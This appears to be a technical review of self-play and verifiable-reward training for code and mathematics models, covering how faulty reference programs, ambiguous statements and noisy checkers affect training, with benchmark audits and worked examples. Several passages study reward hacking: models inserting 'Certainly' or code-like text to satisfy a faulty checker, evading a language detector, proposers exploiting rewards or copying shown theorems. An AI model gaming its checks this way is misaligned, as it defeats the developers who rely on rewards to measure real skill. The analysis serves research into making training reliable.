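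This is weak evidence of a new ability, because the models often failed the same problems again at the next checkpoint. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 10 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The Absolute Zero Reasoner solved none of the 146 problems, but that comparison means little because Jana and colleagues had removed the problems that one of its checkpoints could solve.

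### The same tasks with a different proposer reward

*CompassPlay* includes the most careful rerun of the original system. It starts from the 7B coder model, trains for 200 steps with each of three seeds, and averages eleven evaluations from the last 50 steps so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky checkpoint. The runs all use the same kind of tasks and executed answers, but differ in whether the proposer is trained with the original reward for difficulty, trained with the new reward for matching reference problems in mathematics, or not trained.

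| Version | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Only the solver role trained | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Original reward | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| New reward | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds. The scores aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because two of the three coding benchmarks here test input and output prediction, which the system trains, and the mathematics average leaves out AIME.

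The rerun confirms that training on executed tasks helps in both domains and that most of the gain comes from training the solver. In mathematics, solver-only training matched the original system, whereas in the earlier ablation it trailed by 2.4 points. Each study had only one solver-only run, so the value of training the proposer remains uncertain. The original gain on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, didn't reappear. The score fell from 45.0 to 43.9 in the rerun, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw it rise from 40.0 to 57.5.

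The new reward's advantage in coding is about 3.5 times its standard error, the typical error in such a difference. In mathematics the advantage is only 1.5 times its standard error, so three more seeds could easily shrink that advantage. The new reward takes about a third more computing time. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, roughly what a full run with the original reward uses, the advantage was 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

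### What the executed answers contribute

Execution both filters the proposed programs and supplies the expected outputs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in a similar training loop for output prediction. Their starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, predicted 14 percent of outputs correctly, and training with execution in both roles raised this to 71 percent.

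They then kept the filter but stopped using the executed outputs as reference answers. The solver answered each task 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that agreed with it. If 12 answers were "7", each of those received a reward of 0.75, whether or not 7 was right. Accuracy still reached 67 percent. It was also 67 percent when they used the proposer's claimed output to judge a task's difficulty, so that execution served only as a filter.

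Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward tested, including the one based on executed outputs. The proposer had filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on things like the order of items in a set. In a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output, removing the filter did not cause such a drop as long as the solver's reward came from execution.

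The four-point difference between 71 and 67 percent is the closest available measure of what correct expected outputs add, but Pu and colleagues do not report how much it varies across seeds. Wrong answers can still do harm. Rewarding agreement works when the most common answer is usually right, which is likely for short, repeatable programs that the solver can read, but it would reinforce errors wherever the model tends to make the same mistake.

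Even with the filter and executed answers, accuracy levelled off after about step 440. It had risen quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver practised on stored tasks. All these reruns used models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest model Zhao and colleagues trained had 14 billion, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

The gains show that a model can learn from computed outputs and apply some of that learning to problems that people wrote. The experiments don't test what happens when the reference program misstates the intended task, because in deduction and abduction the solver sees the program. In induction, a misleading message could cause such a mismatch, but none of the experiments counted misleading messages.

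Jana and colleagues' method comes closer to the difficulty, because its proposer writes a new problem in English along with the program. In one published example, the easier problem is to find the largest connected group of open spaces in a grid. The harder version adds that the grid "may have diagonal connections between cells" but doesn't define when two diagonal cells count as connected. The program has to define that, and in an induction task the solver can't see the program.

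## When the written problem and its reference program disagree

Many training systems for programming give the solver a problem statement and score its answer with a hidden reference program. When the two disagree, a solver can do exactly what the statement asks and still fail, because the test only compares its outputs with the reference program's.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Suppose again that a task asks for the second largest distinct value in a list. The task can go wrong in at least five ways:

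| What is wrong | Example | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| The program has a bug | It starts its search from 0, so it returns 0 for [-3, -1, -2] instead of -2 | Both false rejection and false acceptance |
| The program solves a neighbouring problem | It counts ties separately, so it returns 5 for [3, 5, 5] instead of 3 | Both |
| The statement is ambiguous | The word "distinct" is missing, and the program returns 5 for [3, 5, 5] | False rejection, and false acceptance if the writer meant 3 |
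| The program enforces an unstated detail | The task is to return the two largest distinct values, and the program returns [5, 3], so [3, 5] fails | False rejection |
| An input is outside the stated range | The statement guarantees two distinct values, but a test uses [5, 5] | False rejection |

A reference program that solves a neighbouring problem affects the scores in the same way as one with a bug, but the mistake is harder for a reviewer to notice. `sorted(xs)[-2]` correctly finds the second largest item when ties count separately, so a reviewer who reads only the code will find nothing wrong with it.

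If the problem statement is ambiguous, 3 and 5 are both reasonable answers for [3, 5, 5]. The reference program can return only one of them, so a solver that chose the other reading fails the test.

Unstated details include the order of a list, the number of decimal places and the name of a function. The person or model that wrote the program may never have thought of these as requirements, but an equality check enforces all of them.

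A test input outside the stated range can't show that a program is wrong, but it can cause a correct program to be rejected. If the problem statement guarantees two distinct values, a correct program may do anything on [5, 5]. `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` raises an error on that input, so a test that expects 5 rejects it even though it satisfies the statement.

### What repeated values expose

Consider two solvers for the second-largest task. One correctly writes `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. The other writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is also the reference program.

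| Input | Expected output from the reference | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 3, 3] | 3 | 3 |
| [3, 5, 5] | 5 | 3 |

Both solvers pass the first two tests. The repeated 3 in [5, 3, 3] makes no difference, because only a repeated largest value exposes the fault. Without the third test, the system accepts both the right program and the wrong one. Adding the third test makes it reject the right program while still accepting the wrong one.

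If the reference were correct, the third test would instead catch the incorrect program. Better inputs therefore make a correct reference more useful, but they also make a faulty one more harmful.

How often the fault appears depends on how the system generates inputs. A set of twenty random lists, each with three numbers from 1 to 100, exposes it only about a quarter of the time. When the numbers come from 1 to 5, the largest value repeats in 28 percent of lists, and a set of twenty exposes the fault 99.9 percent of the time.

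### Faulty solutions in HumanEval

Reference programs already caused errors when people wrote them. HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a human-written reference solution and an average of fewer than ten tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that raised the average to 764. ChatGPT suggested about 30 inputs per problem, EvalPlus made many small changes to them, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

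Because so many tests depended on the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues wrote and tested their own solution to every problem and compared it with the original. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11 percent. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

One of the ten was meant to decide whether a date is valid. It included this check for months with 30 days:

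```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so this check rejects any day above 30 in any month. The programmer needed brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30`. The fault makes the program reject at least seven real dates a year. None of the original tests exposed it, but a generated test with the date 12-31-1999 did. If the original solution had supplied the expected output for that test, every correct program would have failed it.

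The comparison misses faults that both solutions share, so 11 percent is probably a slight undercount. Liu and colleagues also found that many benchmark statements were too vague about which inputs a function should handle. For 83 of the 164 problems, they added conditions such as `assert n > 0`, which let the tool discard inputs outside the intended range. A developer can also show these conditions to the solver to clarify the statement.

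### Checks on model-written problems

The most direct evidence about model-written tasks comes from *X-Coder*. One model wrote the problem statements, and other models wrote several candidate programs for each. The system took the expected outputs from a vote among the candidates, then chose the best-scoring candidate as the reference program. The researchers checked 150 randomly chosen tasks by hand:

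| What they checked | Share of tasks that passed |
|---|---|
| The task is well defined | 90.0% |
| The chosen reference program is correct | 87.3% |
| The expected outputs are correct | 87.3% |

With a sample of 150, the true error rate for reference programs could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 19 percent.

In 94 percent of the tasks with wrong expected outputs, the statement asked for a function without saying how the program should read its input or print its result, and the expected outputs were empty. The candidate programs had presumably defined the function and printed nothing, so their outputs all matched. A program that printed the right answer would fail these tests.

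The researchers added a filter that rejects tasks with this fault. In the sample, this would leave 132 tasks, about one of which would have wrong expected outputs. The filter might not remove every poorly defined task, since a vague statement can have other faults.

They also discarded about 37 percent of the generated tasks because GPT-5 failed every test, which they took as a sign that the statement was ambiguous or incomplete. That inference is reasonable for such a capable model. But GPT-5 would also fail if the expected outputs were wrong or the problem was very hard, so the 37 percent doesn't measure how many statements were bad.

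*X-Coder* compared reference programs with known answers by applying the same procedure to 500 existing problems from TACO, keeping 20 trusted tests for each. With eight candidates per problem, the chosen programs passed 92.15 percent of the tests. The paper gives their error rate as 7.85 percent, but that is the share of tests failed. Only 85 percent of the programs passed all 20 tests, so 15 percent had at least one fault. The 15 percent figure matters more when a system uses one program to compute every expected output for a task.

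*KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower error rates, but for a narrower question. GPT-4o wrote a solution and a set of tests for each problem. The model wrote the expected outputs itself, so running the solution on the tests compared the model's predictions with its code. The system kept a solution only if it passed every test and the tests exercised every branch of the code, such as both outcomes of an `if`.

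To evaluate this check, they applied it to benchmark problems that already had trusted tests:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solutions that passed the model's own tests | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 381 | 190 | 189 |

The MBPP result depends partly on judgement. Some of the 78 failed the trusted tests only because an ambiguous statement left the input format or numerical precision open, and the researchers read these and counted them as correct. More importantly, the figures come from existing benchmark problems. They show that the check is good at picking out correct solutions to such problems, but they don't measure how many of the dataset's model-written problems are clear or solvable.

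The error rate probably also depends on difficulty, because the system gives each problem up to ten attempts and rewrites both the solution and the tests each time. Let c be the chance that an attempt produces a correct solution that passes its tests, and w the chance that it produces a wrong solution that also passes. If the attempts are independent and the system keeps the first solution that passes, the share of kept solutions that are wrong is

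w / (c + w)

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.5, about 2 percent of the kept solutions are wrong. On a hard problem with the same w but c = 0.02, a third are wrong. Extra attempts keep more hard problems in the dataset, as Xu and colleagues intended, but solutions to those problems are more likely to be wrong.

### OpenAI's audits of repository tasks

Two audits by OpenAI cover tasks taken from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem statement is an issue reported by a user or developer, and the tests come mainly from the code change that resolved it. The solver sees the report and the code but not the tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

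OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the statement:

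- In 35.5 percent, the tests enforced details of the implementation and so rejected many correct solutions.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the statement didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

In one problem, the solver must make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentions. If a solver implements the feature correctly under another name, the tests fail with an import error. Another statement describes only a missing solution to a type of equation, but the developer fixed two other faults in the same change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault in the statement but failed the tests for the other two.

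The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited problems, a sample that o3 often failed. Faulty tests make models fail, so such a sample will contain a higher share of them than the full benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so the rate across all 500 would be 16 percent if every unaudited problem were sound.

Some models passed the tests even when the problem statement didn't give enough information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the statement doesn't clearly require. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that has seen the original change during training can supply details that no reader could infer from the statement.

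OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had two groups of reviewers examine the flagged tasks:

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
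| Software engineers, five per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude any broken tasks among them.

Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading statements and tests that cover too little of the requested feature. Such weak tests cause false acceptance because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent. The model with the best published result had already passed 80.3 percent of the benchmark. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

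These rates don't carry over directly to model-written tasks. As OpenAI points out, developers wrote the reports and tests for one another, often during long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular change. A model-written task usually asks for a short program with a defined input and output, which leaves fewer details for the tests to enforce by accident. But developers have usually reviewed and used the code in an established project, while often nobody has read or used a model-written reference program before it scores answers.

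### Which comes first

A proposer can write the statement first, the program first, or both in one response. The order affects where mistakes are likely to occur.

If the problem statement is written first, the program may not do what the statement asks, or no program may be able to do it. *rStar-Coder* (2025) describes a system that shows a model an existing competition problem and its solution, then asks for a new problem that requires similar skills. The new problems don't have solutions yet, and some may be unsolvable. But writing the statement first lets several models write programs from the same statement, so the system can compare the results.

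If the program is written first, the task always has a solution, because the program itself is a solution, and any mistake is in the description. For example, a model might well describe `sorted(xs)[-2]` as "the second largest distinct value", because that is a familiar problem and the description fits most lists, but "the second-to-last item after sorting" would be accurate. The description also has to mention any odd behavior in the program, such as returning -1 for an empty list.

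Xu and colleagues use both orders. After a solution passes its tests, a model uses the solution and tests to rewrite the problem as an unfinished Python function with examples. These make up 168,000 of the dataset's 447,000 problems. The model can add missing details when rewriting, such as the function's name and output type, but it could also copy a mistake from the original statement or introduce a new one.

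*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* describes OPT-Zero, a system whose proposer writes a problem and its solution code in one response. It first writes a mathematical model, with a quantity to maximise or minimise and a list of constraints, then code that solves the model, and finally a story that presents it as a practical problem. The prompt requires the story to match the mathematics "EXACTLY" and to include every number. Because a language model writes its output in sequence, this order is close to writing the program before the problem, although the proposer can draft the story earlier in its reasoning.

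OPT-Zero's solver receives only the story. The system gets the expected output by computing the mathematical model's best value with standard optimisation software, and it checks that the proposer's code gives the same value. Neither step compares the story with the model.

One published story shows how this can leave a task ambiguous. A factory makes two products with 120 units of raw material and 100 hours of labour:

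| | Profit | Material | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of A | $5 | 2 units | 4 hours |
| One unit of B | $4 | 3 units | 2 hours |

The task is to find how many units of each product give the highest profit, but the story doesn't specify whether the factory can make a fraction of a unit. If it can, the best plan is 7.5 units of A and 35 of B, for a profit of $177.50. If it can't, the best plan is 8 units of A and 34 of B, for $176. During training the system accepts any answer within 1 percent of the expected value, so both answers pass. With a tenth of the material and labour, the best profits would be $17.75 and $17, which differ by about 4 percent, so a solver using the wrong reading would fail.

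In another published story, the task is to find the cheapest way to divide a hackathon's projects among nine categories. Three of the ten constraints each require at least one project from a group of categories, and the other seven set upper limits. The cheapest plan has one project in each of the three cheapest categories and costs 9. The upper limits don't affect this result, so a solver that followed the story would still answer 9 even if every limit were wrong by one project in the story. Each OPT-Zero task has only one expected value, so there is only one chance to expose a mismatch.

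OPT-Zero also discards any problem that the solver gets wrong in all eight trial attempts. This should remove many problems whose stories don't match their mathematics, along with some that are just too hard. It can't detect a mismatch that leaves the answer unchanged, and it may miss one when the solver makes the same mistake as the proposer.

These systems differ in their models, their problems and how researchers checked them, so their results don't show which order produces the fewest mismatches.

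### When a model checks its own work

The simplest check is to show the model its statement and program and ask whether they match, but this can miss a mismatch. If the model wrote `sorted(xs)[-2]` because it associates "second largest" with the second-to-last item of a sorted list, the same association will make the program look right when the model reads it again.

Let e be the share of pairs that are wrong before the check. Suppose the model approves a wrong pair with probability m and a right pair with probability r. The share of approved pairs that are wrong is then

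em / (em + (1 − e)r)

Suppose 10 percent of pairs are wrong and the model approves 95 percent of the right ones. If it also approves 20 percent of the wrong ones, the error rate among approved pairs falls to 2.3 percent. If it approves 80 percent of the wrong ones because it repeats its original mistake, the error rate falls only to 8.6 percent.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2024) gives examples of ChatGPT judging its own code. In one, ChatGPT called incorrect code correct when asked directly. When asked for a test report, it said the code was wrong but gave a faulty explanation. In another, it called correct code correct when asked directly but incorrect in a test report. So a prompt that encourages the model to look for faults can also make it reject good code. ChatGPT was much weaker than current models, so these examples don't show how often such checks fail today.

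Running the code gives better evidence if the expected outputs don't come from the same program. A reference program that always gives the same output for the same input will pass any test whose expected output came from running it. In Xu and colleagues' system, the model writes the expected outputs separately, so a solution can fail when checked against them. On LiveCodeBench, this check rejected 191 of 381 solutions, and only one of the 190 it kept was wrong. If even a fifth of the rejected solutions were wrong, the check reduced the share of wrong solutions from about 10 percent to 0.5 percent.

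The agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also found real faults. They could run tests, read the surrounding code and examine failed attempts. The engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74 percent of cases across the categories of fault they reported. OpenAI concludes that such faults are easier to find than they were a short time ago.

Both results involve statements that the checking model didn't write, so they don't show how well a model finds mismatches when it wrote both the statement and the program. The audit in *X-Coder* is closer to that case, although it used several models. About one in eight reference programs was still wrong after the system compared the candidates with one another.

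Checks based on agreement can also remove the most useful tests. *CodeScaler* (2026) notes that *rStar-Coder*, which compares the outputs of several generated solutions, often discards difficult test cases because too few solutions agree on them. In the second-largest task, if half the solutions overlooked ties, the system might well drop [3, 5, 5] and keep [1, 2, 3]. The remaining tests would no longer reject the right program, but they would also accept the incorrect `sorted(xs)[-2]`.

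## What a wrong reference program does to training

When a misstated task passes the checks, training rewards the solver for agreeing with the wrong program and rewards the proposer more when the solver rarely agrees. If the solver sees only the problem statement, a reward for difficulty can therefore give the proposer more for a misstated task than for a correct one.

### Rewards for a misstated task

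Suppose a problem statement asks for the second largest distinct value, and the tests include lists with a repeated largest value, such as [3, 5, 5]. Suppose also that the solver handles ties as the statement requires in 70 percent of attempts, overlooks them as `sorted(xs)[-2]` does in 20 percent, and fails in some other way in 10 percent. The table applies the Absolute Zero Reasoner's published reward formulas to these invented percentages, so its values are calculated rather than measured in a training run.

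| | Correct reference program | `sorted(xs)[-2]` as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts scored as right | 70% | 20% |
| Solver's reward for the intended answer | 1 | −0.5 |
| Solver's reward for overlooking ties | −0.5 | 1 |
| Proposer's reward at the true solve rate | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Proposer's average reward with eight attempts | 0.30 | 0.63 |

With the faulty reference, training pushes the solver towards overlooking ties, even though most of its attempts were right.

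The proposer's average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.63 because a task that no attempt solves gets no reward. The chance that none of the eight attempts matches the faulty program is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. In the remaining cases the average reward is 0.76, still far more than for the correct task. Training makes highly rewarded proposals more likely whatever the reason for the reward, even if the proposer can't detect that its program is wrong.

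The rule against unsolved tasks works better when the mistake is unusual. Suppose the intended and faulty answers together still make up 90 percent of attempts. If fewer than about 2 percent of attempts overlook ties, all eight attempts usually fail, and the misstated task gets a lower reward than the correct one. A misstated task can still get a high reward if the solver sometimes makes the same mistake.

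The advantage also disappears if the solver adopts the mistake. When 45 percent of attempts overlook ties and 45 percent handle them properly, the two versions of the task earn the same reward. If more attempts overlook ties than that, the correct version is harder for the solver and earns more. Since the version that conflicts with the solver's usual answer earns more, training might leave the solver switching between the two readings instead of consistently wrong.

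### How much random error training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when a checker makes random mistakes. They summarise its quality as

J = P(accepted | right answer) − P(accepted | wrong answer)

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. Training methods that compare several answers to the same task give right answers an adjusted score that is, on average, J/σ higher than that of wrong answers, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, right answers become more likely and the errors only slow learning. If J is negative, wrong answers become more likely. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with various amounts of random error in its rewards. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

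*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an example of this tolerance. Lv and others flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right ones didn't. The model's score on MATH500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with no rewards flipped. With 50 percent flipped, where J = 0, it learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

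A high score after noisy training doesn't always mean that the model learned anything from the rewards. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on many of the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, it could complete more than half of them.

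On the misstated task above, the checker accepts none of the right answers and two thirds of the wrong ones (20 of every 30), so J is about −0.67. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the solver will get worse at that task. Training as a whole could still improve the solver if most other tasks were correct, as it did when Lv and others reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions. But those reversals rewarded any wrong answer, and wrong answers to different questions probably had little in common. A proposer that often overlooks ties would instead reward the same mistake repeatedly.

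### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with answers that a computer can check perfectly, and added specific faults to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Under that checker, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

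The checker did more damage when it wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to arithmetic that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off at 64 percent. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy ended below 1 percent, compared with 86 percent under a correct checker.

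The number of errors at the start didn't predict the damage. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below it. They then changed it to accept near misses on one side only. This stricter checker made fewer errors at first but led to worse results. They suggest that it pushed the model consistently towards overestimating or underestimating.

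To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues calculate the adjusted score that each answer would have received under a correct checker, then average it over all the answers that contain a given feature. Common features with a negative average led to collapse, while rare ones tended to die out. In the second-largest example, answers that overlook ties have an average of −0.7/√(0.7 × 0.3), or about −1.5, and make up 20 percent of attempts. By this measure, rewarding this mistake is dangerous. But their checkers had the same fault on every problem, whereas a faulty reference program affects only its own task. Their experiment also covers only arithmetic.

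Some wrong acceptances seem to do little harm. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak tests for short Python problems raised the reward during training by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.2. A wrong reference program rejects the right answer, which weak tests still accept, so the reward becomes much harder for an honest solver to earn.

### Training on wrong answers and wrong queries

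Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is closer to the misstated task because its errors are specific wrong answers. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips poorly represent real training, where a fixed rule usually compares each answer with a stored one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems whose stored answers were the model's own mistakes. An earlier version of this dataset had supported claims that training tolerates wrong answers, but they found that at least 16 percent of its supposedly wrong answers were right.

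After they removed those, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 than one trained on correct answers. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. But its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct answers, because the stored answers were mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". A proposer that tends to make the same mistakes as the solver could create a similar loop by putting one of them into its reference program.

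Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss was 1.5 points when 10 percent of the answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. The audit in *X-Coder* found that about 13 percent of the chosen reference programs were faulty, so a comparable loss might be a little under two points. This is only a rough estimate, because mathematics answers and programs can go wrong in different ways. Five training methods meant to stabilise learning or correct for errors didn't recover the loss when half the answers were wrong.

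In Zhu and Kang's other experiment, a model learns to turn English questions into queries in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. The system runs the model's query and a reference query written by a person, then rewards the model if the results match. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used collection, and had to correct 372 (62 percent). They trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected examples, and tested them on a corrected benchmark. Models trained on the original examples had accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 percent lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

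This is the strongest evidence here that executing wrong references harms training, and it covers much larger models than the self-play experiments did. However, people wrote the queries, and the error rate was several times higher than in the *X-Coder* audit. The set of examples was also fixed, so no proposer could respond to the rewards by producing more errors.

### Whether misstated tasks build up

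In self-play, a small initial error rate could grow if misstated tasks earn the proposer more reward. Liu and colleagues, who study how much models can learn from self-made tasks, note that several self-play methods improve quickly, then become unstable after a few rounds as the proposer turns to trivial or unsolvable problems. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work attributing the plateau in long runs to a problem generator that exploits its reward. Neither account separates misstated tasks from other bad ones, so neither shows that the share of misstated tasks grows.

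The evidence is clearer that errors can accumulate when the model supplies its own answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the model's most common answer to each question as the correct one. Within roughly 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent. The reward kept rising, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Such a decline isn't inevitable. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labeled an existing set of questions over three rounds, and its labels became more accurate each time. Neither experiment involves a proposer that writes reference programs, so the effect of the difficulty reward on the rate of misstatement is still a prediction from the formula.

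### What the solver can see

The prediction could apply to one of the Absolute Zero Reasoner's induction tasks if the proposer's message is false and only the hidden examples contradict it. It doesn't apply to the deduction and abduction tasks, where the solver can read the program.

The proposer's words also matter when the code is visible. Performance dropped when Zhao and colleagues removed comments from the proposed programs, and they suggest that the solver lost useful hints. Deduction and abduction tasks have no separate message, so the proposer can only leave one in the program.

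A misleading comment does less harm than a false problem statement, because a solver that ignores the comment and follows the code still earns the reward. When the program is hidden, a solver that ignores a false statement has no other information about what the tests expect.

### Other ways to reward the proposer

A different reward can remove the advantage of misstating a task. R-Zero, another self-play system, favours tasks the solver is uncertain about, according to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025). The reward that Chae and colleagues tried, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, also favours such tasks, and would give the misstated task 0.4 and the correct one 0.6.

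This reward never favours the misstated version as long as more than half of the attempts give the intended answer. If 70 percent do, at most 30 percent can match the faulty program, which is no closer to half than 70 percent is. On harder tasks, where fewer than half of the attempts are right, a common mistake could still receive a higher reward. Chae and colleagues also found slightly lower accuracy with this reward.

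The reward in *CompassPlay* is the cosine of the angle between the proposed task's gradient, g, and that of the trusted reference problems, r:

(g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

The solve rate matters only for eligibility, since a task that the solver always or never gets right receives a fixed penalty instead. A misstated task would therefore receive no extra reward for being hard.

But the system calculates g from the answer it treats as correct. In an induction task that answer is the proposer's program, so for a misstated task g would point towards writing the faulty program. If the program used a completely wrong method, this direction might differ enough from r to reduce the reward. A subtle fault would probably make little difference. `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` are nearly identical as text, and the calculation averages over all the symbols in the answer, so their gradients are likely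 to be similar. The solver would still earn its own reward by matching the faulty program.

This reward can also give the proposer an incentive to copy. When the researchers used it for proving theorems, they showed the proposer the theorem whose proof supplied r. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the proposer's eligible proposals were near copies of the theorem it had been shown. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

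Developers can also leave the proposer untrained, which removes any incentive to misstate tasks. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner experiments, training only the solver kept most of the improvement. But the proposer would still write some faulty programs by accident, and the solver would still learn from them.

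## Taking the expected output from a vote among several programs

A fault in a single reference program can make many of a task's expected outputs wrong. To reduce this risk, some systems have a model write several programs for the same problem statement and use the value that most of them return as the expected output. This is called consensus labelling, and it can correct for a fault that only a few of the programs contain.

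### How the vote works

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. A model writes several solutions to one problem statement, each without seeing the others.
2. A model produces test inputs, either directly or by writing a program that generates them.
3. The interpreter runs every solution on every input.
4. For each input, the system groups the solutions by output and takes the largest group's output as the expected output.
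5. If the largest group is too small, the system discards the input or the whole problem.

Suppose five programs are meant to return the second largest distinct value in a list. Programs A and B are correct. C does not handle ties, D starts its search from 0, and E sorts the numbers as text, which puts 10 before 2.

| Input | A and B | C | D | E | Voted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (5 of 5) |
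| [3, 5, 5] | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 (4 of 5) |
| [-3, -1, -2] | -2 | -2 | 0 | -2 | -2 (4 of 5) |
| [2, 10, 3] | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 (4 of 5) |

Three of the five programs are faulty, but every voted output is right because no two programs fail on the same input.

Developers first used this kind of agreement to choose among programs. Some methods generate test inputs without expected outputs, run many candidate solutions on them and pick a solution by how well its outputs agree with those of the others. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaCode, a 2022 system for competition programming, as one of these methods. Consensus labelling also keeps the agreed outputs and uses them to score later answers.

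### What the vote gains

Suppose each of five programs is right on an input with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The vote therefore lowers the error rate from 20 percent for one program to about 6 percent, although programs from the same model may well share mistakes. If each program is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.317 that a majority is right, so the vote is less reliable than a single program.

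These figures are for the worst case, in which all the wrong programs return the same wrong value. If every wrong program returns a different value, two right programs are enough to form the largest group. The chance of having at least two is 0.993 when each program is right with probability 0.8, and 0.663 when the probability is 0.4.

*rStar-Coder* justifies its voting rule by arguing that incorrect solutions tend to produce different outputs, while correct ones produce the same outputs. The argument holds only if the programs make different mistakes and the task allows many wrong outputs. If the only possible outputs are True and False, all the programs that are wrong on a given input return the same value. The argument also fails if the programs misread the problem statement in the same way.

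### One input at a time or the whole set

The table above shows a separate vote on each input. *rStar-Coder*, released in May 2025, has a stricter rule for new problems. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes 16 solutions, and the system runs them on at least 50 inputs. The system accepts the outputs only if enough solutions match each other on all of the inputs. In the example, only A and B match on all four inputs, so the largest group is two of five, or 40 percent. *rStar-Coder* normally requires 60 percent, so it would discard the problem even though all four voted outputs are right.

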